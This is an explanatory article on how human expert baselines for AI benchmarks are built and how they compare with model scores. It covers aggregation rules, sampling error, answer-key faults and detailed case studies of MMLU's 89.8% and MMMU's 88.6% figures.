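# Human expert scores on AI benchmarks: how they are measured and how far they compare with model scores

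## What a human baseline is and the choices that produce one

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, called items, for AI models, together with a rule for scoring the answers. Its makers supply an answer key, which lists the answers that count as correct, and a model's accuracy is the share of items on which its answer matches the key. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 benchmarks, gives GSM8K as an example. GSM8K's items are grade-school word problems, an answer must match the key exactly to be correct, and the score is used as a proxy for multi-step mathematical reasoning.

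A human baseline is the score that people get on a benchmark, or that someone estimates they would get, when it serves as a reference for model scores. An expert baseline is a human baseline from people trained in the subject of the questions. These references are useful because an accuracy of 70% means little by itself. Blind guessing yields 25% when each question has four options, and 70% could be a poor result on a driving-theory test but a remarkable one on a graduate topology exam. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, writes that a model's score usually has no inherent meaning and makes sense mainly beside the scores of other models. But ranking models doesn't show how hard the questions are, so researchers usually put a human score next to the model's.

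Only 32.4% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed include a comparison with people. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) audited 101 reports on benchmarks that ask questions about images and found that 52 had no human baseline and another 28 gave a human score without the number of people behind it. The human scores commonly cited for expert exams are often close to 90%, but the best-known ones come from quite different procedures. The 89.8% for MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across dozens of subjects, is an estimate rather than a score that any group of experts achieved, while the 88.6% for MMMU, a set of university-level questions with images, comes from the best-scoring students.

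### Who answers, and which items

Crowd workers, who earn a fee per task through an online platform such as Amazon Mechanical Turk or Prolific, are at one end of the range. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023) traced the source of the human scores in SuperGLUE, an older set of ten language-understanding tasks. The makers of one task hired 2,257 Mechanical Turk workers. For six others, the SuperGLUE team first gave workers 30 practice items and admitted only those who scored at or above the median, so the human score excluded roughly the weaker half of the people who turned up.

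For *TasteVal*, a test of how well a model designs machine-learning experiments, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) recruited 24 researchers who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. They paid each one to read up on the field for 4 to 16 hours before starting. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) instead calls for a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, because its subject is general intelligence.

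Any of these groups can be the right one, but comparing a model with each answers a different question. If a results table labels a row only "human", the reader has to guess which question it answers. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) therefore ask for the number of people, their qualifications and how the testers recruited them, including any skew, such as all the experts coming from one research group.

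Human answers are also slow and expensive to collect, so people often answer only some of the items. On BoolQ, SuperGLUE's yes/no question task, the workers answered 100 items, about 3% of the test set, while the models answered all of it. A random sample of items is fair in principle, but it makes the human score noisier.

Selecting items by how people answer them is a more serious problem. Many makers use validators, people who answer draft items so that the makers can check or select them. For *ARC-AGI-2*, a set of puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) tested candidate puzzles on 407 members of the public. A puzzle could advance only if at least two people had solved at least part of it. They report that 100% of the puzzles in the final set were solved by at least two people. This shows that every puzzle is within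 human reach, but the 100% reflects the rule used to select the puzzles. Makers who keep only the items that validators get wrong will lower the human score.

### Time, tools and pay

Test conditions can substantially change human scores. Kang and colleagues tested people on 960 two-option image questions from ten benchmarks. People got 66.9% right when they saw the image for 80 milliseconds and then read the question, and 81.0% when they read the question first and looked at the image for as long as they liked. On one benchmark, the gap between the best and worst conditions was 24 points. Of 20 models, 13 outscored people in the 80-millisecond condition and 6 outscored them in the untimed one.

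The 80-millisecond limit makes this an extreme contrast, but the study also includes a less artificial one. V\*, a benchmark about fine detail in large images, has a published human accuracy of 98.95%. On a sample of 96 of its items, participants in the relaxed condition scored 60.6%, even with only two options to choose from. They probably scored lower because they saw each image at a fixed size and could not zoom in. A reader could not have predicted this from the published score. Only one of the 101 reports in the audit states a time limit.

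Access to tools matters in much the same way, because an expert with a search engine is in effect a different test-taker from the same expert without one. Burnell and colleagues propose giving people the same instructions, response format and external tools as the model. Jaffe and Sherburn gave their researchers the same computing budget as the models but barred them from using AI to design experiments or interpret results.

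Among the tasks that Declerck and colleagues examined, participants' pay ranged from $3.60 to $23.75 an hour. They suspect that the lowest rate partly explains why models beat people so clearly on that task, but this is conjecture because the tasks also differ in many other ways. The ARC-AGI-2 testers received $115 to $150 for a 90-minute session plus $5 for every puzzle they solved, which gave them a reason to try hard on each one.

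### Turning several people into one number

Once the answers are in, someone has to choose an aggregation, the rule that turns several people's results into one number. An invented example shows how much hangs on it. Three experts answer the same ten items:

| Item | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | 9 |
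| Expert B | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | 6 |
| Expert C | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | 6 |

The mean score is (9 + 6 + 6) / 30, or 70%. The best scorer got 90%. Under a majority vote, an item counts as correct when at least two of the three experts answered it correctly. This is true of items 1 to 8, so the score is 80%. Under "solved by anyone", one correct answer is enough, and the score is 100%. A model that scores 85% on these items is above the mean and the majority vote but below the best scorer and "solved by anyone".

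The mean describes a typical member of the group. The best scorer may be the most able member or the luckiest. A majority vote, like a committee that votes without discussion, corrects scattered mistakes, as on items 4 to 8, but on items 9 and 10, B and C outvote the one person who knew the answer. This assumes that B and C chose the same wrong option. If all three had answered differently, there would be no majority, and the scorer would need a rule for ties. Kang and colleagues, for instance, count a tie as correct. "Solved by anyone" shows whether an item is within the group's reach, and here it gives a score that no member achieved.

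Benchmarks use all of these methods, sometimes side by side. Among SuperGLUE's human scores, the 80% for one task is an average over four sets of answers, and the 93.6% for another comes from a majority vote of five people per item. For ARC-AGI-2, Chollet and colleagues report that 75% of attempts succeeded when aggregated by puzzle, and 66% when counted over all attempts at single test grids. They also give a figure of 100%, which is the share of puzzles that at least two people solved. On the original version of those puzzles, *H-ARC* (2024) reports that 98.8% of the tasks were solved by at least one of about ten online participants, and notes that the share would rise with more people. In *ARCANA* (Chen, Wang and Wang, 2026), a related set of puzzles, one of six participants solved a puzzle modelled on Kepler's second law. That puzzle counts as a success under "solved by anyone", a failure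 under majority vote, and 17% when averaged across participants.

Jaffe and Sherburn use the best human attempt on each task as their baseline. This is stricter than using the best scorer's results, because different people can hold the record on different tasks, so any one researcher may not have matched the baseline. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 still exceeded it.

Model scores also depend on how many attempts are counted. Pass@k is the share of items that a model solves at least once in k attempts, so pass@1 allows a single attempt. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) ran OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol four times on a corrected set of 49 problems in condensed matter theory. Its average over the four attempts was 87.2%, and its pass@4 was 98.0%. Pass@4 is best compared with the share of items solved by at least one of four people, and pass@1 with the mean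 human score. Comparing pass@4 with the human mean, or pass@1 with the share solved by any of the four people, favours the side that had more attempts.

### Chance error in a single score

Even with every choice fixed, a score would come out somewhat differently on another draw of similar items. The standard error is the typical size of this chance error. For an accuracy p on n independent items, Miller gives it as

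√( p(1 − p) / n )

At p = 0.8 the top of the fraction is 0.16, and the results are:

| Items | Standard error | 95% range (± 1.96 standard errors) |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 7.3 points | 65.7% to 94.3% |
| 200 | 2.8 points | 74.5% to 85.5% |
| 1,000 | 1.3 points | 77.5% to 82.5% |

An expert who gets 24 of 30 items right might have a true accuracy anywhere from the high sixties to the low nineties, in percent. For small tests, even ranges like this are too narrow. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated tests with a known true accuracy and found that at 100 items the usual "95%" range contained that accuracy only 92.5% of the time. They recommend alternatives such as the Wilson interval, which is 62.7% to 90.5% for a score of 24 out of 30.

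Adding people does not make up for having too few items. If three experts answer the same 30 items, there are 90 answers, but using n = 90 in the formula would be a mistake because all three tend to get the same hard items wrong. The formula also doesn't account for how the score would vary with different participants, and three experts are a very small sample of a profession.

Under the best-scorer rule, a baseline from a short test also depends partly on chance and on how many people took the test. Suppose ten people each have an 80% chance of answering each of 30 items correctly. Although they are equally able, the top score among them will average about 27 out of 30, or 90%.

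### Wrong keys and the score ceiling

The answer key can be at fault too. A key error is an item whose keyed answer is wrong, or which has no single correct answer. The score ceiling is the score that someone who always gives the true answer would get, given the key errors. For a benchmark of 1,000 items with 60 key errors it is

(1,000 − 60) / 1,000 = 94%

An expert who answered every question correctly would score about 94% against this benchmark's answer key, or slightly more, because a correct answer will sometimes match the key on an item with two defensible answers. An expert who scores 90% is therefore about four points below that score.

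Sixty in a thousand is a plausible assumption. Physicists working with Ansari and colleagues had to repair 29 of the condensed-matter benchmark's original 50 problems and drop one. After that, GPT-5.6-Sol's average rose from 61.0% to 87.2% with no change in the model or the grading method. The medical questions in *From Small to Large* (2026) were less flawed, and removing 125 items with suspect keys raised every model's accuracy by two to three points. On 94 of the questions that all twelve models missed, at least eight models gave the same answer, and the audit faulted the key for 59 of these. But the auditor was also a language model and may share the other models' mistakes.

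*HLE-Verified* (2026), a recheck of the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam, points out that errors in the answer key can also earn credit for wrong answers, because an answer that reproduces the key's mistake counts as correct. A model can memorise the key through contamination, the presence of benchmark items or their answers in its training data. It can then score above the ceiling, which a person relying on knowledge of the subject could do only by luck.

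A benchmark is saturated when leading models score so near the ceiling that it no longer separates them. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) found that nearly half of 60 language benchmarks were saturated. The paper leaves human baselines out of its definition of saturation because they are often missing or inconsistent, and because models can pass the human score and still differ clearly from one another. Since the true ceiling is rarely known, the paper uses the highest model score so far instead.

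## MMLU: an estimate of 89.8% that no group of experts scored

*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced MMLU, a benchmark of 15,908 four-option multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. Graduate and undergraduate students collected the questions by hand from free websites. Many are practice questions for exams such as the Graduate Record Examination, which American graduate schools use for admissions, and the United States Medical Licensing Examination. Others come from undergraduate courses or from material for readers of Oxford University Press books.

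The questions vary widely in level. One astronomy question is why there is no planet where the asteroid belt is. A clinical one is how many times you should try to put a tube into a patient's vein before handing over to a senior colleague. The Professional Medicine items are simulated licensing questions. In one, a patient has low calcium after thyroid surgery, and the test-taker must identify which damaged blood vessel explains it. The test set has about 14,000 items, with at least 100 in each subject.

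The paper's lower human figure is 34.5%, the accuracy of Mechanical Turk workers with no special training in the subjects. Blind guessing yields 25%, and someone who knew about 13% of the answers and guessed the rest would match the workers' score. Hendrycks and colleagues do not report how many workers took part, how many items they answered or what they earned, and the low score may partly reflect lack of effort rather than lack of knowledge.

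### How the 89.8% came about

Hendrycks and colleagues estimated the higher figure without testing any experts. For each exam that had supplied questions, they took the accuracy of a person at the 95th percentile, meaning someone who outscores 95% of the people who sit that exam. On the medical licensing exam this is around 87%, which they used for Professional Medicine. Where they had no such figure, they made "an educated guess". The average over the whole test came to about 89.8%.

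"Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding" gives only one of these inputs, the 87%, and cites no source for it. Since 87% is below the 89.8% average, the other 56 subjects must average about 89.9%. Some of those values must be guesses, though it is unclear how many, because some subjects have no corresponding exam. Two examples are Moral Scenarios, which asks test-takers to predict what most people would find morally wrong, and Miscellaneous, which includes pop culture. Together they contain 1,678 of the 14,042 test items, or 12%.

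Errors in the guesses could easily move the result by a few points. If, for example, 40 of the 57 values were guesses and each was three points too high, the corrected average would be 40 × 3 / 57 = 2.1 points lower, at 87.7%. No one can check how far off the real guesses were, or in which direction, so the decimal place in 89.8% means very little.

*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* gave a round figure of 90% for expert performance before it included the derivation. The paper first appeared online on 7 September 2020 and reached its third version on 12 January 2021. An early version already describes models as falling short of "expert-level performance (90%)" on every subject, but it has neither the 34.5% nor the 89.8%, while the third version has the derivation. Hendrycks and colleagues may have done the calculation by September and left it out, or they may have started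 with a round number and worked out a justification later. The published versions are compatible with both explanations.

### Whose score it would be

The people at the 95th percentile are mostly students. Medical students and newly qualified doctors take the medical licensing exam, and applicants to graduate school take the Graduate Record Examination. The High School Psychology questions resemble those on the Advanced Placement exam, which American high school students take. The "expert" is therefore a very good high school student in that subject and a very good medical student in Professional Medicine.

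No one person is in the top 5% on all of these exams, so the estimate makes more sense as the score of a team in which one strong candidate per subject answers only that subject's questions. An individual would find that score very hard to match, but it could be too low or too high as a guide to working experts. An academic psychologist would probably do better on school-level psychology than the best pupils do, while a surgeon twenty years out of medical school might well do worse on biochemistry than a student who revised it last month. The paper has no data that would show whether the estimate is too low or too high.

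The 89.8% estimate is based on official exam scores, and no experts answered MMLU's own questions to produce it. MMLU uses practice questions, which may be easier or harder than those on the official exams. Errors were also introduced into some of them when they were copied from the source website into the dataset.

### Faulty items

Gema, Leang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Done with MMLU?*, rechecked 100 randomly chosen test items from each subject, 5,700 in all, and released the result as MMLU-Redux. Annotators checked whether the question and its options were clear, then whether exactly one option was correct, then whether the answer key gave that option. They searched for the original source of each item and compared its answer with MMLU's. When they couldn't find the source, they looked for evidence in textbooks and on government websites.

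The 14 annotators, whom Gema and colleagues describe as human experts, were the paper's own authors, and 14 people cannot be specialists in 57 subjects. As a check, three annotators labelled items in five of the more error-prone subjects. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement), ranged from 0.64 in human sexuality to 1.0 in formal logic. This is high enough to establish that the problem is real, but another team would probably find a somewhat different error rate.

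Virology was the worst subject, with faults in 57 of the 100 items. In 33 of them, the wrong answer was marked correct. One item asks for the word for a virus like influenza that emerges suddenly and spreads globally, but the answer marked correct is not "pandemic". Another asks for the best way to prevent future Ebola outbreaks, and the answer marked correct is to send European and American army teams to West Africa. In other subjects, an econometrics item refers to an "equation 16" that it doesn't include, and some chemistry items have part of the question as option A and are missing option D.

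Professional Law has 1,534 test items, while virology, the subject usually cited for faulty items, has 166. The annotators checked 100 of the law items and found faults in 18, 11 of which had more than one correct option. If the sample is representative, about 276 of the roughly 910 faulty items in the full test are in law and about 95 are in virology.

Gema and colleagues estimate that 6.49% of MMLU's items are faulty, weighting each subject by its size. The estimate depends heavily on 100 law items, and by a rough calculation its standard error is about half a percentage point.

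### The score ceiling

If every faulty item costs a point, the ceiling is 100 − 6.49 = 93.5%. Lucky matches with the key raise it somewhat, and how often they happen depends on the fault:

| Fault | Share of items | Assumed chance of matching the key | Points regained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key gives a wrong option | 1.42% | none | 0 |
| No option is correct | 0.62% | 1 in 4 | 0.2 |
| Several options are correct | 1.54% | 1 in 2 | 0.8 |
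| Question or options unclear | 2.91% | 1 in 4 | 0.7 |
| All faults | 6.49% | | 1.7 |

The shares come from Gema and colleagues, and the chances are assumptions. Together they give a ceiling of 95.2%. The last assumption matters most, since a well-read person can often work out what a badly written question was meant to ask. For someone who always could, the ceiling would be 97.3%.

The expert estimate of 89.8% is 3.7 points below the ceiling without lucky matches and 5.4 points below it with them. But where the estimate isn't a guess, it comes from official exams, whose boards presumably check their answer keys more carefully, so it isn't directly comparable to a score against MMLU's key. If MMLU's questions are otherwise just as hard as the exams, a team that knows 89.8% of the answers would get 0.898 × 93.5% = 84.0% from the sound items alone. Lucky matches and unclear items the team could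 still interpret might raise that to about 87%.

By this estimate, the threshold for "expert level" on MMLU, as the test is actually marked, should have been around 84% to 87%. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 86.4% in March 2023, so it may already have matched the hypothetical team of experts, even though its score was more than three points below the published 89.8%.

The problem can be much worse in a single subject. If a third of the virology keys are wrong, someone who answers every question correctly can score at most 67%, well below the 90% that the early version of the paper applied to every subject. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 60% on virology as a whole and 91% on the items the annotators had found to be sound.

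In law and formal logic, some models did at least as well on the faulty items as on the sound ones. Gema and colleagues suggest that the models may have memorised the answer keys. That is possible, but in both subjects, most of the faulty items have several correct options, so a model that is good at the subject would often match the key even if the key was not in its training data.

### From an estimate to "human experts"

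Later texts gradually dropped the qualifications. *Scaling Language Models* (2021), which introduced DeepMind's model Gopher, listed the 89.8% as "Average human expert performance", though the caption still explained that it was an estimate based on exam results. The word "average" was misleading because it suggested the score of an average expert, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues had averaged over subjects, using people near the top of each exam.

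The number became widely known in December 2023, when Google released the first version of its Gemini models. Google's technical report, *Gemini*, said that the benchmark's authors had "gauged" human expert performance at 89.8% and that the largest model, Gemini Ultra, was the first to exceed it. The public announcement, *Introducing Gemini* (Pichai and Hassabis, 2023), was less careful. It called Gemini Ultra "the first model to outperform human experts on MMLU" and did not mention that the human figure was an estimate. Google's product page showed the 89.8%, labeled "Human expert (MMLU)", beside the results for Gemini Ultra and GPT-4, as if all three were scores on the same test.

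Journalists understandably took this at face value. The technology site New Atlas repeated that the model had outperformed human experts and added, "That's experts, not the average human." By 2025, Chronicle India's *AI Model Outperforming Human Experts* listed 34.5% as the average human score and 89.8% as the expert score. The "average human" label is also wrong, because the 34.5% comes from Mechanical Turk workers, not a representative sample of people.

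### What passing 89.8% showed

Gemini Ultra's score was 90.04%, a lead of 0.24 points. With Miller's formula, the standard error of a 90% score on 14,042 items is

√( 0.9 × 0.1 / 14,042 ) ≈ 0.25 points

so the lead is less than one standard error of the model's own score. The uncertainty in the human estimate comes on top of that and is surely much greater. If Hendrycks and colleagues had guessed just 14 points too low in one subject, correcting it would have been enough to put the estimate ahead.

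The result also depends on how Google ran the test. Gemini Ultra wrote out its reasoning 32 times for each question. If enough of the 32 answers agreed, that answer counted. Otherwise, the model gave the single answer it found most likely without written reasoning. Unlike in pass@32, the model had to settle on one answer without knowing which was right. The method isn't unfair in itself, since people can also work through a problem more than once. But with the more usual method, in which the model sees five worked examples and answers once, Gemini Ultra scored 83.7%, well below the 89.8% estimate for experts that it was supposed to have beaten.

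Google's headline comparison set the 90.04% against GPT-4's 86.4%, which came from the five-example method. GPT-4 was ahead under that method, and it scored 87.29% when Google also gave it 32 attempts. Mai and Liang point out in *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* that the headline comparison was not controlled. They reran 25 models with standardised prompts on HELM, Stanford's framework for testing language models, and got scores that differed from the developers' by up to five points. GPT-4's score dropped from 86.4% to 82.4%. Differences this large make it hard to say in which month, or with which model, AI passed even a fixed threshold of 89.8%.

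The score is still impressive. In 2020 the largest version of GPT-3 averaged 43.9%, and it scored 69% in its best subject, US foreign policy. Three years later Google's model could answer about nine in ten exam questions across law, medicine, physics, history and dozens of other subjects, and it is very unlikely that any one person could do the same. But Google could not show that the model had outperformed human experts, because no experts had taken the test. The model could also average above 89.8% while scoring below the top students in some subjects, as long as it was far enough ahead in others.

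A model that scores below the 89.8% estimate is not necessarily weak. OpenAI's own results table, in *simple-evals*, lists o3-mini-high, a small reasoning model from early 2025, at 86.9% on MMLU and 97.9% on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. MMLU rewards broad knowledge, and a small model can reason well without having memorised as many facts. The scores in that table also come from a different set-up, since *simple-evals* favours plain instructions with no worked examples.

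For newer models, evaluators often use MMLU-Pro, a harder successor that keeps some of MMLU's questions and adds others. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) reports a score of 91.5% on it for Anthropic's model. A model with that score would very probably pass 89.8% on MMLU too, leaving it only a few points below the ceiling. The 89.8% should not serve as the human score for MMLU-Pro, though, because it was estimated for MMLU's mix of exams. MMLU-Pro has a different set of questions, which includes some of the errors that Gema and colleagues found in MMLU.

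## MMMU: 88.6% from the best-scoring students

The expert scores for MMMU, unlike the 89.8% for MMLU, come from people who answered the benchmark's own questions. For *MMMU*, Yue, Ni and colleagues (2023) assembled 11,550 college-level questions with images such as circuit diagrams, medical scans, sheet music and paintings. More than 50 university students, some of them co-authors, gathered the questions from textbooks, lecture materials and websites, and wrote new ones where necessary. The 30 subjects range from music and accounting to pharmacy and mechanical engineering. The team left out law and linguistics because it had trouble finding enough suitable questions with images.

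In one question, the test taker sees three MRI scans of a breast and must identify what caused the abnormality. In another, they must decide whether a political cartoon portrays the United States as an oppressor, an imperialist, a savior or an isolationist. About 94% of the questions are multiple choice, usually with four options, and the rest require a short answer. Most of the questions (10,500) are in the test set. A smaller validation set, which developers can use to tune their models, has 900 questions, 30 in each subject. The human scores come only from the validation set.

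### Ninety students with textbooks

Ninety college seniors took the test, three per subject. Each answered the 30 validation questions in their own subject. They could consult their textbooks but not search the internet. They also had to write out how they reached their answers, a detail that appears only in a later paper on MMMU-Pro, the harder successor to MMMU. The published description is a few sentences long and gives no time limit, pay or recruitment method.

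Yue and colleagues call the students experts and report scores of 76.2% for the worst, 82.6% for the medium and 88.6% for the best. The first version of the paper, from November 2023, had no human scores. According to the news list in the MMMU code repository, the team added them to its public leaderboard on 31 January 2024, and to the paper that June.

Faulty answer keys probably explain little of what the best students got wrong. Annotators reviewed 150 wrong answers from GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model that could read images, and attributed 2% of them to mistakes in the benchmark. GPT-4V got about 44% of the questions wrong, so such mistakes would affect about 1% of all questions and limit the highest possible score to about 99%. But 2% of 150 is three cases, and nobody rechecked the questions one by one, as Gema and colleagues did for MMLU. The true error rate could easily be two or three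 times higher.

### Who the "best expert" is

Yue and colleagues write that "the Best human expert achieves a validation accuracy of 88.6%". This score must combine the results of 30 students, one from each subject, because each student answered only 30 of the 900 questions. The main text doesn't explain how the team chose these 30 students.

The appendix gives part of the answer. It reports the three scores separately for six groups of subjects, and the best scores correspond to these numbers of correct answers:

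107 + 136 + 135 + 131 + 107 + 181 = 797 out of 900, or 88.6%

The overall figure therefore comes from adding up the groups' correct answers. But each group contains at least four subjects, and its "best" score already combines several students.

The MMMU-Pro paper breaks down the students' estimated scores by subject for the 577 validation questions that the new benchmark kept. In 27 of the 30 subjects, the score rises or stays level at each step from the low set of students to the medium set to the high set. If the team had grouped the students at random and then ranked the three sets by their totals, far fewer subjects would be in that order. With no ties, chance alone would produce it in about one subject in six. The "best" score therefore almost certainly comes from taking the top student in each subject.

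The exceptions (art theory, finance and computer science) are compatible with this reading, because the top student on all 30 questions may not be the top student on the 20 or so that MMMU-Pro kept. They also make it unlikely that "best" counts a question as correct whenever any of the three students solved it. If it did, the high set could not have fewer correct answers than the medium set, but in finance the high set has 17 and the medium set has 18.

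The 88.6% is the score of a team of 30 specialists, each the best of three. The 89.8% for MMLU also fits a team better than an individual, but MMMU's team consists of real people.

### How much of the lead is luck

Thirty questions is a short test, and the best of three people on a short test is partly the luckiest. Suppose that the three students in each subject are equally able and that each has an 82.5% chance of answering any question correctly, which is the mean of the three published scores. By Miller's formula, the standard error of one student's score is

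√( 0.825 × 0.175 / 30 ) ≈ 6.9 points

When three values come from the same normal distribution, the highest and lowest are on average 1.69 standard deviations apart. With a standard deviation of 6.9 points for these students, that is about 12 points. The published gap between the best and worst is 12.4 points.

The match holds for each of the three scores too. The expected values here come from exact binomial probabilities:

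| | Published score | Expected if all three are equally able |
|---|---|---|
| Best of three | 88.6% | 88.2% |
| Middle | 82.6% | 82.7% |
| Worst of three | 76.2% | 76.6% |

So the published scores look almost exactly like those of students with equal ability, but we can't conclude that the students really were equally able. The calculation assumes that "best" means the top student in each subject, which the breakdown supports. It also assumes that all questions are equally hard, which is surely false. Some are so easy that all three students get them right regardless of luck.

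Chance can account for considerably less of the gap if the questions differ in difficulty. If every student is certain to answer 20 of the 30 questions correctly and has a 47.5% chance on each of the other ten, the average is still 82.5%, but the standard error drops to 5.3 points. Chance alone would separate the best student from the worst by about 9 points rather than 12. To produce the published gap, the students would also have to differ in ability, with a standard deviation of around 5 points, so ability would contribute about as much as luck.

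A second test with new questions would separate the two. If the students were equally able, the 30 top scorers would drop to about 82.5%. In the example with unequal questions, they would score about 85%. Either way, 88.6% is probably too high even as a measure of the top students' ability.

### Top score or middle score

The results table in *MMMU* lists all three human scores, but the discussion compares models only with the highest. Yue and colleagues cite that score, 88.6%, as evidence of a gap between models and "human expertise". GPT-4o, OpenAI's leading model when they added the human scores to the paper, got 69.1% on the validation set. That is 19.5 points below the best students, 13.5 below the middle ones and 7.1 below the worst.

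*The AI 'College Exam' That Even Top Models Fail*, Make Papers Easy's summary of the paper for a general audience, describes 88.6% as the average score of human experts. That figure came from the best-scoring students, and the average was 82.5%. The Gopher paper had earlier made the same mistake with MMLU's 89.8%.

There are decent reasons to use a top score. It shows what skilled people can achieve on these questions, and it is less affected by participants who were tired, careless or badly matched to the subject. College seniors are still learning, so the best of them may represent working professionals better than a typical senior does. A demanding standard also suits the benchmark's purpose. Yue and colleagues built MMMU to track progress towards "Expert AGI", which they define, following earlier work, as AI that performs at least as well as the 90th percentile of skilled adults across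 a broad range of tasks.

The best of three students drawn at random scores higher, on average, than 75% of the population they come from, which is below the 90th percentile. For n students the share is n/(n + 1), so reaching 90% would take nine students per subject. Yue and colleagues themselves warn that MMMU scores don't map directly onto the 90th percentile of skilled adults.

The 88.6% is a top score, so it would also have been higher with more participants. With ten equally able students per subject instead of three, it would have been about 92%. A model that beat the best of three students could then fall short of "human experts" only because the team had recruited more students.

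The comparison also favors the humans, because the 88.6% uses the highest of three students' scores in each subject, while the model gets one attempt. The middle figure of 82.6% or the mean of 82.5% is a better match for a model's ordinary score. The 88.6% is still worth reporting if it is labeled "best of three students per subject".

### A human score for MMMU-Pro without a new test

Language models could answer some MMMU questions without seeing the image, so Yue, Zheng and colleagues (2024) built a harder version, MMMU-Pro. They had four text-only models attempt each question ten times and dropped any question that at least three of the models got right more than half the time. They drew 60 of the remaining questions per subject and raised the number of options from four to ten, using GPT-4o to suggest new wrong answers and people to check them. The reviewers rejected another 70 questions,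 which left 1,730.

Models answer every MMMU-Pro question in two formats. One presents the text and images separately, and the other puts the whole question in a screenshot or photo. A model's MMMU-Pro score is the average of its scores on the two formats.

A new human study would have been slow and expensive, so Yue and colleagues reused old answers. Three students had already answered each of the 577 questions from MMMU's validation set. With the original four options, the top students got 88.6% right, the middle ones 82.1% and the lowest 75.4%. These scores are almost the same as on the full 900 questions, so removing the questions that models could answer from text alone hardly changed the students' results.

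The team then had to allow for the six extra options. They assumed that a student who had written out a solution would have reached the same answer with ten options, and that a student who had given an answer without any working was guessing. Their first equation only sorts the answers into four counts: with or without working, and right or wrong. The second gives the estimate. If a student answered N of the kept questions, gave U answers without working and got C right with working, then

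estimated correct answers = C + (U / N) × U, with the last term rounded to a whole number

For the top student in clinical medicine, N is 18, U is 3 and C is 14. The last term is 3/18 × 3 = 0.5, which rounds up to 1, so the estimate is 15 out of 18, or 83.3%. Across all subjects, the top students have 491 correct answers with working and the formula adds 2, which gives 493 out of 577, or 85.4%. The estimates for the middle and lowest students are 80.8% and 73.0%. In the table's counts for the lowest set, one column repeats another, so the counts don't add up to 577 and readers can't recompute the 73.0% directly.

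The formula is odd because it treats U / N, the share of answers without working, as the chance of guessing correctly. That chance should depend on the number of options, and with ten options it is one in ten. The paper's text describes a more sensible method, which is to simulate a random choice among the new options. The two methods give similar scores. The top students gave 45 answers without working, and a one-in-ten rule would credit them with 4.5 correct answers instead of 2, for a score of 85.9%.

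It matters more whether those 45 answers were guesses. The top students got 20 of them right, or 44%, whereas guessing among four options should yield about 25%. They probably knew some of the answers and didn't bother to explain them. The middle students got 12 of their 45 right, or 27%, about what guessing would produce. If all 20 of the top students' correct answers reflected knowledge, and the new options misled no one, they would still score 88.6%.

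The paper therefore describes the estimate as a lower bound, but the true score could be lower than the estimate. Some students may have reached their answer by ruling out three options, and ruling out nine is harder. A student who made a small mistake in their written solution could also choose a new option that matches the mistaken result, where none of the original options did. No student answered the other 1,153 questions.

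For the screenshot format, the team reused the same estimates on the grounds that people read text and images together without difficulty. This is probably the safest of the assumptions, as a legible photo of a question is still the same question. There are now four sets of human figures for the two benchmarks:

| Questions | Worst | Middle | Best | Source of the figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU, validation set | 76.2% | 82.6% | 88.6% | Test of 90 students |
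| MMMU-Pro, four options | 75.4% | 82.1% | 88.6% | Same answers, 577 questions |
| MMMU-Pro, ten options | 73.0% | 80.8% | 85.4% | Estimate from the formula |
| MMMU-Pro, screenshots | 73.0% | 80.8% | 85.4% | Assumed equal to the row above |

### Where models stand

On MMMU itself, models have passed the middle students but not the best ones, according to the official validation leaderboard. Klu, a website that collects benchmark results, reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.1 led that leaderboard in July 2026 with 85.4%. OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, is listed with 82.9%, about level with the middle students. The leaderboard is probably out of date, though, since its top entry was from November 2025 and developers of the strongest models now mostly report MMMU-Pro scores.

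The highest model scores come from the four-option version of MMMU-Pro. Vals AI's *MMMU Pro* (2026) lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 first with 90.6% as of September 2026. Six of the 93 entries score above the best students' 88.6%, and 37 score above the middle students' 82.1%. In an earlier version of the page, Vals AI noted that OpenAI's o1, then the leader, was just ahead of the worst students. Vals AI has since stopped testing new models on the benchmark because it is saturated.

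Claude Fable 5.1 leads the best students by 2 points. The standard error is about 0.7 points for the model's score and 1.3 for the students', so this lead could be chance. The model's 8.5-point lead over the middle students is too large to be chance, but some of it may come from contamination. The MMMU team published the answers to the test set in February 2026, and most of MMMU-Pro's questions come from that set.

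On the versions with ten options or screenshots, the leading models score close to the 85.4% estimated for the best students. Klu lists OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra at 84.7% on MMMU-Pro in October 2026, as measured by the testing company Artificial Analysis, and at 85.5% on the screenshot version in OpenAI's own tests. Neither score's difference from the human estimate means much, because a different assumption about 45 unexplained answers could move that estimate by three points. Both scores are well above the 80.8% for the middle students.

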